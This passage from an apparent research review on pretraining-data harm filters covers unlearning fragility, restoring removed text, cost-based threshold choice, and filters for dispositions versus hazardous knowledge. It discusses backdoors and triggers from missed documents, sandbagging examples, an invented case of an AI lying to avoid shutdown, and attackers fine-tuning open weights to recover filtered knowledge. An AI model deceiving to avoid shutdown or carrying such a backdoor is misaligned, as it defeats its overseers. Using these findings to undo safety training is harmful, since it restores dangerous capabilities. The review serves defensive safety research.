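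The second round of fine-tuning taught the opposite of the first, so these experiments show how easily someone can undo post-training on purpose, but not that its effects fade by themselves. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing for such fading when they fine-tuned their post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models stayed about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training, with no sign of the reversion that Ji and colleagues' work predicts.

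Refusals may be more fragile than the choices Tice and colleagues measured. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless math sharply weakened refusals. A developer can't count on post-training to keep suppressing what a model learned from harmful documents the filter missed, especially if customers fine-tune the model.

### Why unlearning is easy to undo

Teaching a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. Unlearning methods try to remove that knowledge after pretraining, ideally so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the harmful documents.

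Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a leading unlearning method. RMU is designed to push a model's internal activity on the target subject in a random direction while leaving its activity on other text unchanged. The unlearned model's loss on medical text fell steeply after a few steps of fine-tuning on medical papers. Before fine-tuning, that loss was three times that of the model trained with medical tokens removed, which made RMU seem more effective than filtering.

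Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to match an unfiltered one, and the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much. Unlearning also lost robustness faster than filtering as the models grew.

Attackers don't need text on the target subject to recover some unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that had unlearned biosecurity facts and regained some of them after fine-tuning on harmless general text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that a model retrained without the relevant documents should not recover the facts this way. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not recover the filtered knowledge when fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

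Unlearning seems to affect how a model uses its knowledge more than whether it has that knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks that had learned logical rules. Erasing a rule often left the network's parameters close to their earlier values, so a small change in almost any direction might bring the rule back. Alternatively, training on other rules may directly reverse the erasure's changes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that unlearning can suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it, though its theory covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning.

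Some tests exaggerate how much a model still knows. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model to test its remaining knowledge can teach it the answers. This may explain some of the recovery after fine-tuning on medical papers, but not the recovery after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the facts.

Other tests make unlearning look better than it is. Many ask a model to forget invented facts that it learned in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that such facts disappear much faster than facts learned in pretraining. When a filter misses a harmful document, the model learns facts from it in pretraining.

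Overwriting knowledge with false information has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on the target subject to include either subtle or obvious errors, then added the rewritten papers to the midtraining data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

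### Putting harmless documents back

A developer who has removed too much knows which documents are gone. In the 500-million-document example, the removed documents contain about 10.5 billion tokens, which would fit easily into a 50-billion-token midtraining stage.

However, 475,000 of those documents are harmful. Suppose the developer checks the removed documents with an accurate scorer that takes too much compute to run on the whole corpus. It clears 90% of the harmless documents and 5% of the harmful ones. The developer recovers about 9 million harmless documents but also restores 23,750 harmful ones, almost as many as the filter originally missed. Even so, this check covers only about 2% of the corpus, whereas finding the harmful documents the filter missed would mean searching the other 98%.

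Later training can restore simple facts very well. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued the pretraining of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on dated records about people. The model's accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and it kept its general ability. Restoring a whole subject is harder. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that developers have struggled to teach models a specific body of new knowledge through continued pretraining, and that models learn facts gradually and partly forget them between exposures.

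The restored text should also be mixed with other text. Continued pretraining on one subject alone can damage a model's general abilities, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) explains. Midtraining reduces this risk by keeping general text in the mix. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), some fairly small models forgot the first kind of text they had trained on when later training left it out entirely.

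Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a version with dual-use knowledge (which has both good and bad uses) trained back in. They expect this retraining to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. They base this on an appendix experiment with models of up to 521 million parameters, in which filtering was much less effective when it started late.

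That experiment supports the suggestion only indirectly, because the models saw medical text first and filtered text afterwards, and restoring data reverses that order. Starting the filter late also changed both how much medical text the models saw and when they saw it. Restored text should work well if the amount mattered most, but it might work less well if early text has a special influence.

Their fine-tuning experiments are more direct evidence, since the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi's model needed only 100,000 tokens. But on exams about biology relevant to bioweapons, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. That is a lot of text for an attacker to collect, but it is less than 0.1% of the developer's training budget, so a developer could restore far more.

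O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use facts given in the prompt, so a search tool can fill some gaps without further training. A model trained without text on how doctors examine warts, for example, could look it up. But this works only if the model runs a search, and it is unlikely to search for the meaning of a remark that it doesn't recognize as an insult.

### What late text leaves unrepaired

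In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the data curation company DatologyAI, tested whether late exposure to a subject can replace early exposure. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, with or without a small share of repeated text on one subject. Then they fine-tuned all the models on that subject for as long as it helped. The last column shows how far early exposure closed the gap between the smaller model and a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the subject only in fine-tuning.

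| Subject | Reduction in loss from early exposure | Share of the larger model's advantage gained |
|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 23% |

Baek and colleagues attribute the lower loss to less overfitting (memorizing the training text instead of learning general patterns from it). A model overfits quickly when fine-tuned on one subject, but general text mixed in during pretraining slows this. Adding 10% or 20% general text to the fine-tuning data did not close the gap. The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they already predicted the subject better and needed to change less.

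These losses differ by 2% or less, so late training closed most of the gap. Late training probably works better for documents that a harm filter removed by mistake, because most are ordinary web pages and the filter usually keeps similar ones. Chemistry, which is closer to web text than music notation is, benefited least from early exposure.

A filter that removes almost everything on a subject makes later repair harder. In a smaller experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, Baek and colleagues varied how much ordinary Japanese text the models saw in pretraining. Seeing translations early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

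Late exposure is sometimes better. With only 30 million tokens on a subject, the models did better if they saw them in the last tenth of pretraining, because a longer period meant repeating them too many times. Early exposure can be better for text that teaches a general skill instead of facts. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that artificial, abstract data improved question answering when models trained on it before ordinary language, but brought no average improvement when they trained on it afterwards. Few of the documents a harm filter removes resemble such data.

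Text about harmful topics may be the hardest to replace late in training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model saw only safe text until they added treated versions of harmful pages, such as the rewrites and refusals from Maini and colleagues' experiments. They added these from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

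With ordinary text generation, the model that never saw treated text was the least safe before post-training. The models that first saw it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, and they stayed safer than the safe-only model after post-training that included refusals. After the models were then trained on math, the one that started at 20% gave the best results.

The gap left by safe-only pretraining could therefore be repaired during pretraining, but post-training alone didn't fully repair it. A short midtraining stage may not be enough either. Even when treatment started 60% of the way through pretraining, 240 billion tokens of training remained, almost five times as many as in Tice and colleagues' midtraining. Models that started earlier also saw more treated text, although safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

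Starting at the very beginning made it easiest to distinguish safe from unsafe text using the model's internal activity. It also worked best with a method that discards possible continuations if the model expects them to be unsafe. Every schedule treated the harmful pages, so the experiment doesn't show how well later training repairs the effects of missed documents.

### Finding the error first

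A developer has to find an error before repairing it, and gaps in knowledge are easier to find than bad behavior that appears only in rare situations. A developer can have a language model write questions based on a sample of the removed documents, then compare the filtered model's answers with an older, unfiltered model's. This would reveal gaps that general benchmarks miss. Users also tend to notice when a model can't answer an ordinary question.

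No such list exists for missed documents. Exams can reveal hazardous knowledge if they cover the right subject, and tests like Tice and colleagues' can reveal a general tendency to choose badly. But all of these can miss a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models produced text as predictable as that of clean models. The 50 to 100 examples that nearly removed a backdoor from GPT-3.5 Turbo are of little use to a developer who doesn't know the backdoor exists.

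Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant their own harmless backdoors, at different rates, to see which survive the whole training process. This would measure how well post-training removes planted behavior in general, but it wouldn't reveal what a model had accidentally learned from missed documents.

### When the gap is deliberate

Anyone with a model's weights can train the model on text the filter removed, whether by mistake or on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, but the computing cost would not deter a determined attacker.

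Easy repair therefore helps when a filter has removed harmless text, but it also makes dangerous knowledge easier to restore. Methods that make dangerous knowledge harder to restore may also make it harder to recover harmless knowledge removed by mistake. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed almost nine times as much text to catch up as the document-filtered one. If the token filter had also hidden harmless biology, restoring it would presumably have taken more text too.

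This matters less when users can reach a model only through the developer's service, because the developer decides which filtered material to add back through later training and who can use the retrained model. Before releasing open weights, a developer should restore what the filter wrongly removed, since ordinary users may lack the data or skill to do so.

The ratings below are judgments based on this evidence. For wrongly removed documents, the target is what the filter was meant to keep out.

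| Error | Target | How detectable? | How repairable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed documents | Hazardous knowledge | Fairly easy to detect if an exam covers the subject, hard for obscure facts | Hard, because fine-tuning can quickly undo unlearning |
| Missed documents | Disposition that appears in ordinary situations | Fairly easy with broad tests of behavior | Partly, and best when post-training targets it |
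| Missed documents | Disposition that appears only after a trigger | Very hard without knowing the trigger | Often easy once known, unreliable before that |
| Wrongly removed documents | Hazardous knowledge | Easy with questions based on the removed documents | Mostly easy for the developer, by restoring text or adding a search tool |
| Wrongly removed documents | Disposition | Harder, because tests must measure how the model judges and handles harmful topics | Partly, with enough suitable text during pretraining, less so with post-training alone |

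## How can the two costs be measured and turned into a threshold?

A developer should remove a document when keeping it would do more expected damage than removing it. If the cost of a miss and the cost of a wrong removal are both constant, a simple formula gives the best threshold. In practice neither is constant, because the damage from one more missed document depends on how many others the filter has missed, so the developer has to compare the total costs of several thresholds. The developer can use experiments to estimate how each threshold changes a model, but still has to judge how much those changes matter.

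### The rule for constant costs

Let *p* be the probability that a document is harmful, C_FN the cost of missing a harmful document (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of wrongly removing a harmless one (a false positive). Keeping the document has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Removal is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrong removal, the threshold is 1%, so the developer should remove even a document with a 2% chance of being harmful.

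The rule needs true probabilities, which raw scores rarely are. Rathi and Radford, for example, trained their token scorer on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens, although medical tokens are much rarer in web text. Elkan's correction for such a mismatch is easiest to write in odds:

odds in the corpus = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in the corpus / base-rate odds in the scorer's training data)

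Suppose half of a scorer's training examples were harmful, but only 1 in 1,000 documents in the corpus is. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a document is harmful. Correcting for the lower rate of harm in the corpus multiplies those odds by 1/999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. This assumes that the harmful documents in the corpus resemble the harmful training examples, and that the harmless documents resemble the harmless examples.

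A developer can also set the threshold without probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that only requires the scorer to rank documents well. The developer tries many thresholds on labeled documents, multiplies the two error counts by their costs, and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. The labeled documents must have the same proportion of harmful documents as the corpus, or the developer must reweight them.

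### What belongs in each cost?

Measuring the two costs from different baselines is an easy mistake to make. Elkan found it in a widely used set of German loan data. The cost table listed a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

Removing a harmful document also deprives the model of any useful text in it, and perhaps of some practice at recognizing abuse. C_FN should therefore be the damage from keeping the document minus the loss from removing it. For some toxic text that difference might be negative, and the developer should then keep all of it.

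The costs can also differ between documents. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent credit card payment loses the amount of the payment. In a corpus, missing a virus protocol presumably does far more harm than missing an insult, so a filter could use a much lower probability threshold for removing suspected protocols.

The threshold also depends on what is done with flagged documents. Minder and colleagues added comments averaging 53 tokens to them, so a false positive did little more than add those tokens. They also deliberately added comments to an equal amount of harmless text so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only next to harmful content. With C_FP this close to zero, a slight suspicion of harm is enough to justify a comment.

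### Choosing a point on the curve

The same rule picks a point on the curve of recall against false positive rate. With base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the expected cost per document in the corpus is

*b*(1 − *R*) × C_FN + (1 − *b*)*F* × C_FP

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with the slope

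change in *R* / change in *F* = (1 − *b*) × C_FP / (*b* × C_FN)

The best operating point is where the curve has this slope. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the curve is steeper than this, because once it is flatter, the extra wrong removals outweigh the benefit of catching more harmful documents.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the slope is 999 if the two costs are equal, and a real scorer could reach that only near the start of the curve, if at all. If a miss costs 999 times as much as a wrong removal, the slope is 1. For a rare target, underestimating the base rate tenfold has almost the same effect as underestimating C_FN tenfold.

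The table uses a corpus of 500 million documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, and three invented operating points. The last column shows how many more harmless documents the filter removes for each extra harmful one it catches, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed | Wrongly removed | Wrong removals per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 500,000 | 0 | |
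| High | 90% | 1% | 50,000 | 5.0 million | 11 |
| Middle | 99% | 6% | 5,000 | 30.0 million | 555 |
| Low | 99.9% | 20% | 500 | 99.9 million | about 15,500 |

Suppose one miss is as bad as 1,000 wrong removals. The combined harm from both errors is then equivalent to 500 million wrong removals without a filter, 55 million at the high threshold, 35 million at the middle one and 100 million at the low one. The middle threshold is best. Moving to it from the high threshold removes 555 more harmless documents for each extra harmful one caught, which is fewer than the 1,000 that a catch is worth. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes about 15,500 for each extra catch.

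The average can hide this. Overall, the low threshold removes only 200 harmless documents for each harmful one, so it looks worthwhile at a cost ratio of 1,000. It is much better than no filter, but almost three times as costly as the middle threshold.

The middle threshold is the best of the three for any ratio from 555 to about 15,500, so the developer doesn't need to know the ratio exactly. Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of comparison because people seldom know the costs or the base rate precisely.

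### Limiting one error instead

A developer who can't estimate how bad a miss is can instead limit one error rate and minimize the other, which is called the Neyman–Pearson approach. In the example, a developer who lets the filter miss at most 1% of harmful documents would choose the middle threshold, as would one who lets it remove at most 10% of harmless documents. Either limit still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is, because the middle threshold is best only if a miss is between 555 and 15,500 times as bad as a wrong removal.

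When the threshold is set so that the measured error just meets the limit, the true error is often above the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and the true error was above 5% in about half of them.

Their solution leaves a safety margin. For a harm filter, the developer would score a set of known harmful documents that the scorer has not trained on, and sort them by score. The threshold must then be low enough that the true miss rate has only a small probability δ of exceeding the limit α. This takes at least

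log δ / log(1 − α)

documents. For a limit of 1% and a δ of 5%, that is 299, and the threshold then has to be as low as the lowest score among them. With 1,000 documents, the developer can set it higher, at a level that misses 4 of them. Missing 10 would match the limit exactly and leave no margin. A limit of 0.1% takes at least 2,995 documents.

The guarantee holds only if the known documents are a fair sample of the harmful ones in the corpus. Getting such a sample is as hard here as in an audit of recall.

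### When the costs are not constant

Let *H*(*m*) be the total damage from *m* missed documents and *L*(*w*) the total loss from *w* wrongly removed ones. The damage from one more miss is then *H*′(*m*), and the loss from one more wrong removal is *L*′(*w*). These marginal costs replace the constant ones in the rule:

*p* > *L*′(*w*) / (*L*′(*w*) + *H*′(*m*))

The slope condition likewise becomes (1 − *b*)*L*′(*w*) / (*b* *H*′(*m*)). Moving the threshold changes *m* and *w*, which changes both marginal costs, so the developer can't calculate the right threshold in one step.

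The marginal rule can also mislead. If all the damage appears once the filter misses 250 documents, one more or one fewer miss makes no difference at almost any other count. Under the rule, no single removal would seem worthwhile, even though removing enough documents would prevent all the damage. Comparing *H* + *L* across operating points avoids this mistake.

The next table does that for the three invented operating points. Without a filter, the harmful documents would do 100 units of damage, and removing each 1% of the harmless documents counts as a loss of 2 units. The rows differ only in how damage depends on the number of harmful documents missed.

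| Damage from misses | No filter | 90% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to their number | 100 | 12 | 13 | 40 |
| Proportional to the square root of their number | 100 | 34 | 22 | 43 |
| All at once, at 250 misses | 100 | 102 | 112 | 140 |
| All at once, at 250 misses that teach the same lesson | 100 | 102 | 12 | 40 |
| All at once, at an unknown number of misses | 100 | 92 | 69 | 63 |

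In the proportional case, a miss costs about 500 times as much as a wrong removal. This is just below the break-even ratio of 555, so 90% recall is slightly better than 99%.

The square root represents cases where the first small dose does much of the damage, as in the experiments with brand preferences and unsafe images. Each extra harmful item caught by raising recall from 99% to 99.9% then prevents ten times as much damage as an item caught by the 90% filter. The best choice moves to 99% recall.

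If any 250 missed documents are enough to do all the damage, none of the three filters helps, because even the strictest one misses 500. The developer would do better to skip filtering and look for another defense. A filter can help if the 250 documents must all teach the same lesson. The fourth row shows the result if 2% of harmful documents, or 10,000, teach the most common lesson. The 90% filter leaves 1,000 of these, which is still more than 250, and is slightly worse than no filter. The 99% filter leaves 100, which was too few for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and stricter filtering brings no further benefit.

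A developer is unlikely to know the critical number, so the last row assumes that it is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold ranges between 100 and 100,000. Within these limits, each tenfold cut in misses lowers the probability of damage by about 33 percentage points. Expected damage therefore grows gradually with the dose, even though actual damage jumps at a single unknown point, and the strictest filter becomes the best choice.

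Each wrong removal should also do more damage as the filter removes more, because the first pages it removes on a subject have close substitutes in the corpus, while the last ones may have none. If the loss grows with the square of the share removed and is still 12 units at 6%, it is 0.3 units at 1% and 133 units at 20%. This changes the best choice only in the last row, where the total cost is now 69 at 99% recall and 157 at 99.9%.

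However, the cost per document may not keep rising. Once a filter has removed nearly everything on a neighboring subject, lowering the threshold further removes pages on more distant subjects, where losing a page probably matters less.

### Training small models at several thresholds

The most direct way to estimate the total costs is to train a model at each threshold, then test it on both the target and the retained domain. Rathi and Radford did this with models of 521 million parameters and filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. This method doesn't require estimating a cost for each document, because each model's test results reflect the combined effect of all the errors at its threshold.

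The results still come in different units, such as loss on medical papers and loss on biology papers. The developer has to decide how much biology knowledge is worth giving up to remove a given amount of medical knowledge, and no experiment can settle that. For real hazards, the developer must also estimate how likely someone is to misuse the knowledge.

The corpus that is better for a small model is not always better for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three random seeds. In about 80% of comparisons between two corpora, the one that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for models with 1 billion, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time. Corpora filtered at neighboring thresholds are more alike than most of those pairs, so tests on small models would probably identify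 the better threshold less often.

Random variation adds to the difficulty. Accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across runs of the 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. With that much noise, a developer would need about 63 runs at each of two thresholds for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. It helps a lot to measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On five benchmarks, this let Magnusson and colleagues predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

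Training settings can also reverse the result of a comparison between corpora. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with a version that had more near-duplicates removed. A model with 125 million parameters did better on the original at one learning rate (the size of each training update), but better on the stricter version at a slightly higher rate. Large-scale developers tune the learning rate to their data, so a comparison at one fixed rate may favor the wrong corpus.

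For a single training step with learning rate η, the change in a model's loss on test text is approximately

−η (*g*_test · *g*_train) + ½ η² (*g*_train · *H* *g*_train)

Here *g*_test and *g*_train are the directions in which the loss rises fastest on the test and training text, and *H* (not the damage function used earlier) describes how the test loss curves. The first term depends on how closely the two directions align, while the second grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small models at about a thirtieth of the usual rate. The small models' ranking of 23 corpora then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with 1 billion parameters.

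This method measures the cost of wrong removals better than the cost of misses. Wang and colleagues ranked corpora by loss on general text, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor or a tendency to deceive. A small model trained at a tiny learning rate may never learn such behavior. For weapons knowledge, researchers can only test small models on a stand-in such as medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of their medical scorer, so we can't tell how much their results depend on documents it wrongly removed or on branches of medicine it missed.

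### Planting harmful documents and withholding harmless ones

A developer can estimate *H* and *L* with separate experiments. For *H*, they could start with a strictly filtered corpus, add, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 harmful documents to separate copies, and train a model on each. The results would show whether the damage grows steadily or jumps.

Pages that scored just below the threshold, and that people have confirmed to be harmful, are a better sample of a filter's misses than openly harmful pages. Openly harmful pages are easy to find, but a real filter would catch most of them. Even the better sample leaves out harmful pages that the scorer rates far below the threshold. For dangerous knowledge, the experiment would also mean deliberately training a model on the text that the developer wants to keep out.

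The starting corpus is never completely clean. The image models that Friedrich and colleagues trained without images labeled unsafe still produced unsafe images in 16.6% of tests. Some unsafe output remained with other safety filters too, and the rate rose to 23.1% with real images instead of synthetic ones. Only the increase above this baseline measures the harm from the planted images.

The developer should also measure that increase after post-training. In Friedrich and colleagues' work, the gap between models trained on no unsafe images and models trained on about 10% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points after further fine-tuning. Measuring only before fine-tuning would have overstated the effect of the unsafe images by about 40%.

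To estimate *L*, a developer could train one model on data that excludes everything the filter removed, and another on data that excludes only the harmful documents among them. The difference between the two models is the loss from the wrong removals. A third model, trained without the same number of randomly chosen harmless documents, would show whether that loss comes from having less text or from losing the wrongly removed documents in particular. All three should get the same kind of replacement text.

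Sorting the removed documents into harmful and harmless ones requires a more accurate scorer than the filter's own. This second scorer's mistakes make the comparison less precise, and any harmful documents it labels harmless make the estimate of *L* too low or too high.

An experiment that withholds documents from training can reveal only the losses its tests cover. Tice and colleagues filtered with a broad word list, and all their models still did about equally well on benchmarks of general ability. That suggests wrong removals did little harm on average, but it leaves open what the models lost on narrower subjects. Tice and colleagues think such a list is probably unsuitable for production models. They were testing whether text about AI affects behavior, and wrong removals mattered less for that than they would for a product.

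### Extrapolating with scaling laws

None of these experiments is affordable at full size, so a developer may want to extrapolate from small models. A scaling law is a formula fitted to models of several sizes that predicts the results of a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues used a common form,

loss = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

where *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the data. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy. None of the eight versions they tried chose between corpora more reliably, for the same compute, than a simple comparison of small models of one size.

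For a harm filter, the developer would fit two curves at each threshold, one for the target and one for the retained domain. Small errors in the fit grow quickly when the curves are used to predict the loss of a much larger model. If the full-size model uses 10,000 times as much compute as the small ones, an error of 0.01 in α produces an error of about 10% in the part of the loss that compute can reduce. This error could easily exceed the difference between two thresholds.

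A scaling law is also reliable for larger models only if the trend continues, and Rathi and Radford warn that theirs could reverse in very capable models. If a skill appears only in large models, results from small models will show no trend to fit.

### Predicting what a document will do

All the methods so far use a scorer that judges content, then try to estimate the consequences of its errors. A developer could instead predict how a document will change the model and remove it if the predicted damage exceeds the benefit. This would remove text that looks harmless but makes a model worse, and keep text that only looks harmful.

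In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested whether such predictions are possible for fine-tuning data. They built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given behavior.

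Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. The best scored 0.65 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen, Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.80. In their system, a language model searches the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns. The system then uses the report to rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages bad behavior. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the behavior appeared after other training runs and how often the model being fine-tuned showed it beforehand.

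They also used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public post-training dataset. All had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The forecast-based filter removed 24.4% of them, while a language model that judged content without the forecasts removed 10.9%. To check whether the forecast-based filter had removed the right conversations, the researchers also deleted the same number at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning on each version increased the rate of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

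| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecasting clearly helped the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, and the researchers have no tested explanation. In a fourth model, the increase was close to zero whatever they removed. When another model held 1,500 long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated its behavior, forecast-based filtering was not clearly better than no filtering.

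The forecasts helped a classifier find bad examples that Chen, Lee and colleagues had mixed into harmless data. The share of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) examples it caught rose from 2% to 21%. A more neutral instruction without forecasts raised it only to 9%.

This method is not ready for setting a pretraining threshold. It mainly estimates how risky a whole dataset is, while a filter needs an estimate for each document. It also gives the probability that a behavior will increase, not the size of the damage. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, where a model can read a good part of the data. Having a model search 500 million documents the same way would be very expensive. In pretraining, a document's effect may also depend on many others that the forecaster never reads.

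### Do larger models need stricter or looser filters?

Rathi and Radford found that strict filters become more selective as models grow, which favors a low threshold for large models. But Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough compute, models trained on unfiltered text outperform those trained with any of the quality filters tested, which seems to favor a high threshold or no filter.

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on general text, so anything a model learned from the removed pages counted as a gain. Rathi and Radford measured the target and retained domains separately, and counted learning about the target as a failure. If a larger model learns more from each page, it also loses more when a page is removed, whether that page is harmful or harmless. A filter can therefore remove more harmful knowledge and more useful knowledge as models grow.

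Suppose that an unfiltered small model needs a fifth of a filtered one's compute to perform as well on medicine, and 90% of it to perform as well on biology. For a large model, the figures might be a thirtieth and 80%. The filter is more selective at the larger scale, because the gap between medicine and biology is wider, but it also sets the large model back further in biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, stricter filters led to worse predictions of all kinds of text.

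The supply of data also differed. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text along with model size, so their larger models got more new text even after filtering. Mohri and colleagues trained their models many times on a fixed sample, and their filters removed far more text than most harm filters do.

More compute doesn't make every kind of bad text harmless either. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They found few such contradictions in a small check of web pages related to exam questions. But the text a harm filter targets also stays harmful with more compute, because it does more harm the better a model learns it.

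The best threshold depends on whether *H*′ or *L*′ grows faster. While a developer has plenty of unused text, *L*′ comes mostly from gaps in neighboring subjects. Large models can fill some of those gaps from the pages that remain, so a low threshold is easier to justify. When new text runs out, every wrong removal also takes away something the model could have learned, and the best threshold rises. Mohri and colleagues cite a similar result by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, who found that looser quality filters work better with more compute in models that handle images and text.

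But a developer who is short of text can loosen the quality filters before changing the harm filter. The quality filters have probably removed most of the recoverable text, and recovering it doesn't have to let more harmful documents through as long as the harm filter checks it too.

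## Should filters for dispositions and for hazardous knowledge be set differently?

Filters for dispositions and for hazardous knowledge should usually be set differently. A filter for a narrow body of hazardous knowledge should catch almost all of it, even if it also removes many harmless documents. A filter for dispositions can miss more, because the developer can counter the missed text with examples of good behavior. This advice works badly for subjects such as hacking, where dangerous and useful text overlap, and for bad behavior that a few similar documents can teach. Developers have disclosed little about where they set their thresholds.

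### How the two targets differ

| | Narrow hazardous knowledge | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| How does harm grow with misses? | Quickly at first, and one document can carry a rare fact | Probably quickly at first, then more slowly |
| Can added text make up for a miss? | No | Often, if it covers similar situations |
| Does the target have clear limits? | Fairly clear, thanks to technical vocabulary | No, it runs through fiction, news and research |
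| How useful is the text the filter removes? | Mostly useful to specialists | Often useful, for example for recognizing abuse |
| Who can undo the filter? | Anyone with the weights and enough of the right text | Anyone with the weights and some bad examples |

The biggest difference is that adding examples of better behavior to the training data can weaken a bad disposition, but adding harmless pages, however many, won't remove a virus protocol the model has learned.

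Suppose a filter misses 250 stories in which an AI lies to avoid a shutdown, and the corpus also has 2,250 stories in which an AI in that position tells the truth. By the earlier rough formula, *n*/(*n* + *m*), the model will predict a lie 10% of the time. A stricter filter that cut the misses to 25 would lower this to 1.1%. Adding 22,500 honest stories instead would lower it to 1%. At 1,000 tokens each, the added stories would make up less than 0.005% of a 500-billion-token corpus. In the invented example with three thresholds, the same tenfold cut in misses meant wrongly removing 25 million more documents.

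The shape of the harm curve distinguishes the two targets less clearly. For both, the first misses seem to do a disproportionate share of the damage, so the last few percent of recall are the most valuable. But a developer gains from this only if the scorer can find those last documents. If damage grows with the square root of the number of misses, raising recall from 90% to 99% cuts the damage by 68%. If a tenth of the harmful text also looks so harmless that the scorer misses it at any threshold, the same improvement on the rest cuts the damage by only 24%. Dispositions are closer to the second case, because subtly bad advice or a correct answer from a misaligned model can pass any scorer that judges content.

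High recall may also help less with dispositions than with hazardous knowledge, because a model can write abuse without specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered data. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of unwanted answers could also elicit such answers from them.

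### Where this advice breaks down

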